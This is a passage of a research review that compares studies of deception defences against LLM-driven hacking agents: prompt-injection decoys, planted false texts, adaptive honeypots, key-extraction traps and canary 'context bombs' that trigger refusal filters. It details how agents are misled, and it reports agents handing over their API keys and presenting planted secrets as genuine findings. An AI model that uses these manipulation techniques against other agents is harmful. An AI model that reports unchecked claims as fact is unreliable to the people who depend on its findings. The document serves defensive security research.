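In the passive version, the instruction leads the agent into a fake file system that creates new folders as the agent opens old ones, so the search never ends. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese tested Mantis on three very easy practice machines, because on harder ones the agents would often have failed anyway. Three agents, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attacked each machine ten times per set-up. They captured the flag in 134 of 150 runs without Mantis and in 5 of 150 with the passive version. Once inside the fake file system, the agents showed no sign of leaving, even when a folder listed thousands of others. Most of Mantis's failures happened when the agent could not break into the decoy and moved on to a real service, so it never received the instruction.

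Another version hacks the attacker's machine in return, but its developers acknowledge that legal and ethical objections limit its use.

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, relied mainly on misinformation. They developed 15 techniques for planting text in places such as log files and web pages, and only one of them requires prompt injection. Some of the texts make a valuable target look worthless, and others give the agent many false leads.

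The researchers ran PentestGPT with GPT-4o on 11 practice machines, three times with ten planted texts on each machine and three times without. The agent never broke into a machine with planted texts, which the paper reports as a 100% success rate for the defense. But it also failed on four of the machines when they had no planted texts, so the evidence comes from the other seven. On those, it got in during 14 of 21 runs without the texts and none of the 21 runs with them. The effect is large, but the experiment covered only one agent and one model, and the texts came from the combinations of technique and location that had worked best in earlier tests.

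### A retest with newer models

For the AgentSnare study, Wang and colleagues created 13 planted texts based on six tactics from this earlier work and tested them against six newer models. On average, the texts influenced fewer than four of an agent's 20 steps.

They then planted all 13 texts around 15 applications from CVE-Bench and had four models attack each application three times. The agents exploited the real application in 29 of the 60 model-application pairs, the same number as with no defence. Eight of the texts had no visible effect on the agents' actions, and the other five each diverted an agent for only one or two actions. The agents ignored texts unrelated to what they were investigating, and quickly checked and dropped most of the rest.

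It is not clear why the results differ so much from the earlier ones. Newer models may be better at checking what they read. The earlier studies used models from 2024, while the four attackers in this experiment were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.3 and MiniMax M3. However, *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark with 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, found that greater capability does not by itself make a model resistant. It tested injected instructions, whereas many of the 13 texts made false claims.

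The retest's traps were also simpler than the originals. Wang and colleagues adapted the tactics to web page comments and other text that an agent's tools return. They represented Mantis with a single text and left out the decoy service that an agent has to break into first. The retest is therefore weak evidence of how the full Mantis system would work against newer models.

The studies also counted success differently. In tests of single techniques, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues counted a false claim as successful if the agent copied it into its notes. By this measure, the techniques worked 55% to 68% of the time on average, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues counted only effects on the agent's behaviour. An agent that writes down a false claim, checks it and moves on would count as fooled in the first study but barely affected in the second. This difference cannot explain the results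 on the 11 practice machines, where the researchers counted actual break-ins.

Poor memory may explain some of those. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues added about 60 irrelevant tasks to PentestGPT's task list, the agent chose an obviously valuable task in about 20% of cases, down from 100%. Wang and colleagues used a newer, more autonomous version of PentestGPT, which may handle irrelevant tasks better. The retest did not run the original traps against current models and agents, which would help separate these explanations.

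### How AgentSnare works

Wang and colleagues concluded that fixed texts fail because they give an agent nothing more to find when it investigates. AgentSnare therefore builds more of the decoy as the agent explores it.

A proxy, a program that passes requests between visitors and the application, adds pointers to a fake maintenance login. It does not change how the application works, so the real flaw remains open to attack. The login leads to ShadowOS, a simulated computer. When the agent looks for something that does not exist there yet, a small language model, $M$, proposes what it should find:

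$$(\tilde{o}_t, \Delta W_t) = M(h_t, a_t, W_t, F_t, q)$$

The model receives the history of the agent's visit ($h_t$), the agent's latest action ($a_t$), a ledger of everything already established about the decoy ($W_t$), the leads that could plausibly come next ($F_t$) and a profile of the real application ($q$). It proposes a reply ($\tilde{o}_t$) and any new facts needed to support it ($\Delta W_t$).

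An ordinary program called the virtual kernel then checks the proposal. The reply has to suit the agent's command, agree with the ledger and contain no real secrets. If the proposal passes, the kernel adds the new facts to the ledger and handles later requests about them without the language model.

Suppose an agent opens a settings file, and the model generates one that names a database and an account. If the agent later looks for the database, the kernel makes sure it exists and matches the file. Anything the agent deletes stays deleted. The list of possible leads also limits how much the decoy reveals at once. For example, a settings file may contain a login, but not an unrelated way to become an administrator.

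Wang and colleagues trained the small model on simulated attacks. At each step, a larger model wrote three possible replies, and a simulated attacker reacted four times to each. The software kept the reply that most often led the attacker to continue exploring the decoy. With four reactions, a reply could get only five possible scores, so ties were probably common. The software broke them by favouring replies that drew the attacker into new material, then those that aroused less suspicion. The training data contained 24,807 of these choices and nothing from CVE-Bench.

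The resulting model has 4 billion parameters and runs on one graphics card. Even with 32 attackers at once, the typical delay per command was about 0.16 seconds.

### AgentSnare's results

Wang and colleagues compared AgentSnare with two other honeypots, Cowrie and HoneyLLMd, that used the same pointers and fake login. Cowrie has a fixed file system and scripted replies, while HoneyLLMd uses a language model to adapt its replies.

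| Defence | Tool calls that went to the decoy | Completion claims based on decoy evidence | Real applications exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| 13 planted texts | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 85 of 294 (28.9%) | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 369 of 517 (71.4%) | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 648 of 724 (89.5%) | 0 of 60 |

Each pairing counts as exploited if any of its three runs succeeded, so AgentSnare protected the real applications in all 180 runs. The difference from HoneyLLMd is too large to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.0002, treating the pairings as independent). But even with no defence, the agents failed in 31 of the 60 pairings. For the other 29, the results are compatible with a true failure rate for AgentSnare of up to about 12%.

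AgentSnare prevented every break-in, which is surprising because only half of the tool calls went to the decoy. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 13 of the 15 applications without a defence, and with AgentSnare it still had about half its calls for other work. Timing may partly explain the result. Most of the calls aimed at the decoy or the real application went to the decoy in the later part of a run, when an agent might otherwise have finished its exploit. Agents also claimed about four times per run to have finished with AgentSnare, compared with 1.6 for Cowrie, so they may have spent much of their effort collecting and submitting worthless proof.

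Wang and colleagues tested which parts of AgentSnare mattered by removing or replacing some of them, with another model, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, as the attacker. The attacker exploited six of the 15 applications when they had no defence and none when they had the full system. It exploited three when the small model that writes AgentSnare's replies had no special training. When the more capable GPT-6 Luna wrote the replies instead, the attacker exploited one application, or four without ShadowOS. This suggests that a consistent fake world helps even when a strong model writes the replies. But a difference of three applications out of 15 could easily be due to chance, so the contribution of each part is uncertain.

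### AgentTrap and the agents that resisted it

AgentTrap, the honeypot that Wang, Yu and Sun tested, had a much smaller effect, reducing the share of successful attacks from 95.8% to 79.2%. It places a decoy page that normal visitors have no reason to open beside the real application. If an agent keeps probing the page, AgentTrap makes it look increasingly vulnerable, then requests the key the agent uses to access its language model.

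The agents handed over the key in nine runs (18.8%), all of which used one of two scaffolds with a DeepSeek model. With the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash, these scaffolds handed over the key in all six runs and never exploited the real application. With the more capable DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they handed it over in three of six runs but exploited the application in five. At least two runs therefore did both, so the trick did not always protect the application.

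Wang, Yu and Sun found two reasons why agents kept their keys. In three scaffolds running on Claude models, the model recognised the request as an attempt to steal the key and refused. Another scaffold, Strix, ran its tools in an isolated environment that could not reach the key, so the agent could not have handed it over even if the model had complied. Neither protection would necessarily stop an agent from wasting time on a decoy.

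Several differences between the experiments could explain why AgentSnare had a larger effect. The real vulnerability in the AgentTrap experiment's application was easy for the agents to exploit, and they nearly always succeeded when there was no defence. AgentTrap also offered a single decoy page, while AgentSnare offered a whole computer to explore. Because the experiments used different applications and mostly different agents, the gap between their results does not measure how much better one design is.

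### Moving attackers to a copy

In both AgentSnare and AgentTrap, an agent can return to the real application at any time. Roh and colleagues tried to remove that option by sending a detected attacker to an isolated copy of the application. Security researchers proposed similar designs for human attackers as early as 2005, but Roh and colleagues applied the idea to language-model agents and used language models to plan the decoys.

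Before an attack, one model reads the application's code and lists up to ten places an attacker might target. A second model designs decoy pages, false hints and fake credentials around those places. Both are Claude Opus 4.8, and neither gets a description of the application's known flaw. Planning took 7 to 16 minutes and cost a little over $2 per application.

During the attack, a program called a router decides where to send each request and classifies every visitor as normal, suspect or confirmed. It marks a visitor as suspect after a suspicious request or a burst of requests for missing pages. It confirms a visitor as an attacker if they touch a decoy, use a fake credential or attack one of the predicted places. From then on, it sends all of that visitor's new requests to the copy, which has its own data and a fake secret.

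Roh and colleagues compared no defence, this static plan, and an augmented version with stricter router rules and a language model that added new decoys to the copy during the attack. They first used Claude Opus 4.8 as the attacker on 40 CVE-Bench tasks. They then ran ARTEX, the attack framework seen in real intrusions, on the same tasks and later on 20 new ones with different applications and flaws.

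| Outcome | Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | ARTEX, 40 tasks | ARTEX, 20 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real application compromised, no defence | 26 | 20 | 15 |
| Real application compromised, static plan | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Real application compromised, augmented version | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deflected to the copy, static plan | Not recorded | 14 | 12 |
| Deflected to the copy, augmented version | Not recorded | 21 | 14 |

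The result for Opus 4.8 is the weakest evidence that the defence would work elsewhere, because the researchers had developed the defence on those tasks and against that attacker. The 20 new tasks are a better test, but their flaws had been public for years, so some of them may have been in the planning model's training data.

### Invalid runs

With the static plan, ARTEX compromised none of the real applications in the first 40 tasks, but only 31 of those runs were valid. One application never started, the set-up of another failed, and in seven runs ARTEX used a web tool that the rules prohibited. Excluding these nine runs could make the defence look better than it is, but by at most two compromises, compared with a total of 20 without a defence. Roh and colleagues checked the seven runs with the prohibited tool, and none of them compromised the real application.

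The researchers also excluded a successful run from the control arm because one of the agent's tools had tried to fetch something from outside the test. Restoring it would make the defence look slightly better. With 31 valid runs and no compromises, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the compromise rate is 11.2%.

### Deflected exploits

With deception, ARTEX still produced working exploits on 61 of 120 tasks across the four combinations of task set and defence, but they worked only on the copy. Without a defence, it compromised the real application on 35 of 60 tasks. Comparisons of matching tasks showed no significant drop in its ability to find a working exploit, although with one run per task they could have missed a moderate drop.

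The defence therefore protected the application mainly by diverting the attack to a copy, rather than by making the agent less capable. The owner still has to fix the flaw, but records of the attack on the copy can show where it is.

The real application was at risk only before the router confirmed the attacker. With the static plan, confirmation typically took six requests and 27 seconds on the CVE-Bench tasks, and five requests and 20 seconds on the new ones. In two of the 31 valid CVE-Bench runs, harmful requests reached the real application first, but they did not compromise it. In another run, ARTEX sent more than 31,000 requests to a nonexistent page before it opened a decoy.

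The planning model identified the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans for the CVE-Bench tasks. On six tasks where it missed the flaw and ARTEX had succeeded without a defence, ARTEX was still detected because it touched a decoy or attacked something else on the list. An attacker that went straight to the flaw might not have been detected. Opus 4.8 may have got past the defence this way on five tasks, but Roh and colleagues lack the detailed router records to check.

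### False secrets in the reports

ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of the 120 tasks with deception. In 20 of these, it had no working exploit even on the copy, so the false finding came from bait alone. In seven other runs, it recorded a fake secret but expressed doubt, and in 18 the secret appeared only in tool output.

Noticing one decoy did not always make ARTEX doubt the others. In five runs, it called one item a decoy but reported another planted secret as real. In one of these, it tried a password from a planted file and concluded that the password was bait when the login failed, but it still reported a secret key from the same file as genuine.

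Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs with deception, but this does not prove that it is harder to fool than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model behind ARTEX. Besides the general instruction to be sceptical, Opus 4.8 got examples of suspicious items and was asked to note any decoys it saw. The two models also worked in different scaffolds and reported their findings differently. Clients could still learn from the ARTEX result to check any secret in an agent's report against the real system.

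### When adaptive decoys help

Adaptive decoys seem most useful when the defence depends on keeping an agent engaged. The adaptive decoys AgentSnare and HoneyLLMd protected more applications than Cowrie, which is static. But Cowrie reduced the number of exploited applications from 29 to 19, so a static decoy that an agent can explore may work much better than a planted comment.

In the shadow-copy study, the router moved an attacker to the copy after a single request to a decoy. The static plan already stopped every ARTEX attack on the real application, so the augmented version could not improve on that result. Against Opus 4.8, the augmented version reduced compromises from five to one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). If the improvement was real, the extra router rules could explain it just as well as the adaptive decoys, because those decoys appeared only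 after the attacker had moved to the copy.

The augmented version may have made ARTEX's reports less accurate. On 51 matching tasks, ARTEX reported a fake secret in 17 runs with the augmented version and 10 with the static plan, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.17). The language model that added the decoys cost nearly $2 per attack, so a defender would want clearer evidence of a benefit before paying for it.

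### Real visitors and attackers that adapt

A defence for a public website has to leave ordinary visitors alone, but these experiments provide little evidence about whether the decoys do. Wang, Yu and Sun plan to measure interference with legitimate users in future work. In the shadow-copy study, the router classed even the simple link-following visitor as suspicious in two runs, because one application had broken links. If the router moved a real customer to the copy, it would never move them back, and an order placed there would not reach the shop.

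Roh and colleagues also gave the attacker its own connection to the router, so the router could always group the attacker's requests correctly. On a real site, many people may share a network address, and one attacker may use several. A confirmed attacker who returned under a new identity would start again as a normal visitor.

It is also uncertain how well these defences work against attackers who expect them. Wang and colleagues tested AgentSnare against Rouxii, an agent built to look for honeypots, running on GPT-5.4. Rouxii based 77.6% of its completion claims on decoy evidence, compared with 96.5% for GPT-5.4 in the main experiment, which suggests that it was more careful about what it submitted. It exploited none of the 15 applications with AgentSnare in place, but it had exploited only three without a defence, so the test was not very demanding.

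Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that making an agent more suspicious of planted texts also made it reject more harmless information. The texts worked 84% of the time against an unprepared GPT-4o agent. Two strongly worded sets of instructions reduced this to about 1% or less, but the agent then rejected at least 94% of harmless information, which made it useless for penetration testing. With a combination of several detection methods, the texts worked 14% of the time and 25% of harmless information was rejected. Even then, an agent that met ten texts would fall for at least one about 78% of the time if the results were independent, which they probably are not. This estimate also depends on how often a 2024 model copies false text into its notes, and the AgentSnare retest suggests that newer models lose little time to such text.

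None of the experiments used the two OpenAI models that solved the Zero Energy range. Opus 4.8 was the only attacker to compromise a real application protected by the shadow-copy defence, and the study does not show whether a more capable model would do so more often.

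## Experiments with planted credentials and false documents

Tracebit published three studies, in June, July and October 2026, of agents that already have a working login to a company's cloud account and are looking for more access. These experiments start later in an attack than those using decoys around a web application, where the attacker is still outside.

Tracebit sells canaries, so it had a large commercial stake in the results. In its post introducing the June study, it called AI attackers "an existential threat to a company like Tracebit", because they might spot decoys designed to fool people. Tracebit had raised $25 million from investors by then, and it released the July technique as a product four days after publishing the results. It also built the range, chose the traps and wrote the scoring code. Outside checks are therefore more important than usual, though this is no reason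 to dismiss the figures.

### The range and the task

The range is a copy of a corporate account on Amazon's cloud, AWS, with about 300 resources such as databases, servers and stored passwords. Cox explains in the July paper that deliberate mistakes in its settings open ten attack paths. On the easiest paths, the agent only has to collect poorly protected credentials. Others require several moves between accounts or end in administrator rights.

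Each agent starts with the keys to a low-privilege account. In July, its instructions were to act as an authorised attacker, explore the whole environment, have as much impact as it could without destroying anything, and be stealthy where possible. Setting off a canary alert did not end the run.

The studies define success differently, so their percentages can't be compared directly. In July, "full compromise" meant administrator rights plus a lasting foothold, the most severe of five levels of impact. In October, a run counted as successful if the agent completed any one of nine objectives, which is much easier.

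### June: canaries as an alarm, and the effect of a warning

In the June study of ten models and 951 runs, the agent touched a canary before its first critical action in 95.9% of the runs that reached administrator access. The median time to the first touch was under two minutes, according to Tracebit.

Defenders care most about successful agents, but these agents may also have explored more of the account than the others and so had more chances to touch a canary. About one in 24 successful attacks reached its first critical action without a prior alert. The eight-minute warning reported in *Webinar* (Brucato, 2026) is a median, so half of the warnings gave defenders less time than that.

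When the researchers also told some agents that deception might be present, the share of runs that ended in full compromise fell from 20% to 3%. This comparison uses 599 scored runs in four conditions and leaves out more than a third of the 951 runs. If the four conditions were about equal in size, there were roughly 30 full compromises without a warning and four or five with one. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce such a gap. But weaker models seldom achieve full compromise in any condition, so most of the evidence probably comes from a few strong models.

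The result does not show that warned agents were better at avoiding canaries. They may have left real targets alone, spent their time on checks or given up sooner. An attacker might accept some loss of success if a warning made an agent stealthier, but not if it only made the agent overcautious.

### July: text that sets off a refusal

For the July study, the researchers put a short text inside a canary. The text had little to do with hacking and referred to a subject that a model's safety measures treat as dangerous or forbidden. Tracebit calls such a text a "context bomb". Texts on sensitive biological topics worked best against American models, and texts on Chinese politics worked best against Chinese models hosted by Chinese companies.

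The study covered five models and 152 runs. Cox reports these changes:

| Model | Outcome | Account without decoys | Account with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack path completed | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Any attack path completed | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack path completed | 80% | 22% |
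| All five | Administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| All five | Full compromise | 36% | 1% |

An average of about 15 runs per model in each condition is enough to detect effects this large, but not to show that the defence never fails. If Opus 4.8 had 15 runs with the text and none succeeded, its true success rate could still be as high as about 20%.

These results measure refusal, not false belief, because the text contains nothing untrue about the account. Tracebit's September follow-up, *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models*, distinguishes refusals that a model learns in training from separate filters that a hosting company runs on the model's input and output. It describes the July texts as aimed at those filters. A filter that cuts off the conversation would stop the agent regardless of how the model would have responded, so in some cases the model may not have made any decision.

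The July texts did not stop Qwen, another open-weight model, so the September researchers tried injecting an instruction to halt. In early tests, this stopped both the ordinary Qwen3.8-27B and an "abliterated" version, altered to refuse less. That result measures obedience to planted instructions, so it isn't evidence of false belief either.

The altered versions were also worse attackers, reaching administrator access in 2.3% of runs, compared with 20.5% for the original. Given the total of 82 runs, those percentages are consistent with one success in 43 runs and eight in 39. Tracebit warns that the set-ups differed in other ways, including a new system prompt, so removing the refusals may not have caused the drop.

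The July study compared a control account that had no decoys with an account that had a canary containing the text. It had no third account with an ordinary canary, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the text from that of the canary. The text probably caused most of the difference, since agents in June often went on to gain administrator access after touching a canary. The researchers had also screened many candidate texts in a smaller simulation and discarded most of them, so the results show how well carefully selected texts work against particular models. Those results could change whenever a provider changes its filters.

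Cox also writes that the strongest agents "fall the hardest". This is partly because a model that succeeds in 93% of runs has further to fall than one that seldom succeeds. Success rates fell most for severe attacks, which usually required an agent to explore so much of the account that it found the text. An agent could sometimes finish a minor attack before finding it.

### October: nine traps and a false report

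The October study came closer to testing whether agents believe false information. It widened the term "context bomb" to cover documents, service responses and apparent attack paths that shape what an agent decides to do next. The researchers tested seven models against nine of these traps, one at a time and then all together, in 773 runs of up to two hours.

Most of the traps waste an agent's effort. One gives it encrypted material that takes real work to break, and another offers a recovery service that makes it wait and retry. A trap called Grandstanding is designed to get the agent to reveal its access and intentions. All nine traps are fixed in advance, so unlike adaptive decoys, they incur no model fees for the defender during an attack.

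The code-breaking trap delayed GLM-5.3's attacks without preventing them. With the trap, the model took an average of 31.2 minutes to reach its first objective, up from 4.0, but it still reached one in all ten runs, as it did without the trap. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* describes a run in which GLM-5.3 encountered 825 pages from a decoy service and recognised that the supply was effectively endless. The model either recognised this late or continued afterwards.

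The fake penetration-test report that labelled real targets as canaries was probably both the simplest trap and the most effective single one against four of the models. GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek together reached an objective in 39 of 40 control runs, but in two of 40 when the report was the only trap. According to Tracebit, some agents accepted the warnings and stopped early without touching targets they could have exploited.

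This is the clearest evidence in the three studies that false information can derail an agent. The report gave the agents a reason to avoid the right targets, rather than exhausting them or triggering a filter. It could have worked even if they weren't certain it was true, since an agent trying to avoid detection may avoid a target it thinks has only a modest chance of being a trap.

The report also avoids Cox's objection that defenders do not write an attacking agent's prompt. By planting a document, they can still warn the agent, and even choose which targets the warning applies to.

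The same effect could also weaken authorised tests. A client's network may contain documents that are unintentionally wrong or out of date, and an agent that trusts them could fail to report serious weaknesses.

### All nine traps together

With all nine traps in place, the seven models reached at least one objective in 13 of 70 runs (19%), compared with 70 of 71 in the control. The average number of objectives per run fell from 2.48 to 0.23. The four models that did badly with the fake report alone reached no objectives in 40 runs. The other eight traps could have added little to that result, because the report alone had already cut their successes to two.

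The combined traps also slowed the agents. With the traps in place, no agent reached an objective in the first five minutes, whereas 41 of the 71 control runs did. Tracebit treats this measure as exploratory, but the difference is very large. The delay would help a security team that might otherwise have only a few minutes between an alert and a serious loss.

Model fees per completed objective rose 23-fold, from $1.33 to $31.10, for the six models with complete records. Spending per run rose only 1.6 to 3.9 times, depending on the model, so most of the increase reflects the lower success rates. Even $31.10 is little to a criminal who expects to steal something valuable. Tracebit concedes that some attackers have plenty of time and money and can run many attempts at once, and it considers keeping them from their goal more valuable than raising their costs.

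An attacker could undo much of the protection by retrying. Claude Opus reached an objective in three of its ten runs with all the traps in place. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success and the attempts were independent, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. A defender would need to use the alerts to cut off the attacker's access before the later attempts.

### Models that the traps did not stop

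OpenAI's Astra resisted deception best in the October tests. With all nine traps in place, it still reached an objective in eight of ten runs, although its average run lasted 81 minutes instead of nine. Some of that time may have come after the first objective. Tracebit found that Astra reached objectives sooner with the fake report than without it, possibly because a sceptical reader can use a list of supposed traps to find the interesting resources. With about ten runs, the difference in speed could also be luck.

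Tracebit writes that it has "already found more capable models harder to deceive". Astra's results fit this, but a test the following month, in November, makes the pattern less clear. Tracebit ran six of the models in a modified version of ARTEX. The agents reached an objective in 11 of 59 runs with all nine traps. They had done so in 58 of 60 runs in an account with no canaries or traps.

| Model | October, all nine traps | November, ARTEX with all nine traps |
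|---|---|---|
| Astra | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 9 |
| Claude Opus | 3 of 10 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek | 0 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The overall rate was almost the same in both tests, at about 19%, but Astra went from the most successful model to the least. Its drop from eight successes to none is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), though GLM-5.3's apparent improvement could be. Only two of the 60 control runs across all six models failed, so ARTEX was not simply too weak for Astra to use. Resistance to deception therefore seems to depend on the combination of model and scaffold. In a team of agents, for example, one agent may pass a false claim to another without the evidence needed to check it. The experiment did not test that explanation.

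### Why a warning mattered in one study and suspicion did not in another

*Honeyquest for LLMs*, a questionnaire by Prinos and colleagues, seems to conflict with the June result. *Hacking the Hackers* reports that models that identified a trap while reasoning still marked it for attack 73.4% of the time. In Tracebit's range, merely suggesting deception cut full compromise by 85%.

Both findings could be right because they measure different outcomes. The questionnaire recorded whether a model chose a trap, while the 20% and 3% figures show how often agents successfully attacked real resources. Warned agents might have touched as many canaries as unwarned agents and still succeeded less often against those resources.

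An agent told only that deception may be present doesn't know which resources are fake, so it may begin to doubt the real ones, whereas a model that suspects one line in a questionnaire can still trust the rest.

Having tools and many steps could then magnify a small change in behaviour. Suppose full compromise requires an agent to take $n$ risky steps, and a warning multiplies its willingness to take each one by $r$. Its success rate changes by a factor of $r^n$. The fall from 20% to 3% is a factor of 0.15, and with five risky steps

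$$r = 0.15^{1/5} \approx 0.68$$

A warning that made the agent about a third less willing at each step would therefore be enough. The same change would look modest in a questionnaire with a single answer. *Honeyquest for LLMs* had no unwarned group for comparison, so it could not have detected a change of any size.

The instructions may also have mattered. The questionnaire had no penalty for marking a trap, whereas Tracebit told its agents in the July prompt to be stealthy, which gave them a reason to avoid targets that might raise an alarm. If the June prompt included the same instruction, a warning would have made it far more relevant. The penalty was only implied, though, because agents on the range could continue after an alert.

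Models may also take a warning from their operator more seriously than their own suspicions. The October study suggests that this is at most part of the explanation, because four models acted on the fake report even though it came from the environment.

The most likely explanation is a combination of the stealth instruction and the number of steps, but nobody has tested this directly. *Rouxii* includes a pair of questions that would help test one part of it. An agent reads the same scan report and chooses its next action, once with a warning about honeypots and once without. Everything else stays the same, so any difference must come from the warning or chance. A fuller test would run complete attacks, vary both the warning and the penalty for setting off an alarm, and count canary touches as well as successful attacks.

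### Excluded runs, small groups and replication

The October study excluded refusals, provider blocks and technical failures, which could have made a trap look more or less effective than it was. The fake report's effect is too large for these exclusions to explain easily, though they could more easily account for the study's smaller differences. Tracebit counted 40 runs with the report, of which 5% succeeded. To raise that rate to even 50%, it would have had to exclude another 36 runs that would all have succeeded.

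The small number of runs is a bigger problem for claims about individual models. Seven models in 11 conditions make 77 groups, with about ten runs in each. When an agent fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 28%. The study also allows 70 comparisons with a control group. Even if none of the traps had an effect, three or four of those comparisons would probably look significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The pooled results are much better supported than any claim that a particular trap works on a particular model.

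All the runs also took place in AWS ranges that Tracebit designed, with weaknesses and traps that it had placed there itself. A real company's account might contain fewer routes to important data, so each diversion would hinder the attacker more. Or it might contain so much clutter that an agent would never open the fake report.

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of any of the three studies. The November test repeated the October traps with a different scaffold, but the same company ran it. Ghifiardi's *Optional Traps* is independent and used canary credentials, but it tested only a small model on a single service. It found that the canary added no protection once the real leak was closed.

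Wang and colleagues' retest of 13 planted texts is the most relevant outside evidence, and it suggests the opposite. The texts did not protect any web applications, and the models had little trouble checking or ignoring them. A claim that a resource is a canary is harder to check, because the obvious test is to touch the resource, which would set off the alarm if the claim were true. This may be why one false report had so much more effect than the 13 planted texts. An independent team could test this explanation by giving the same agents both kinds of claim in the same environment.
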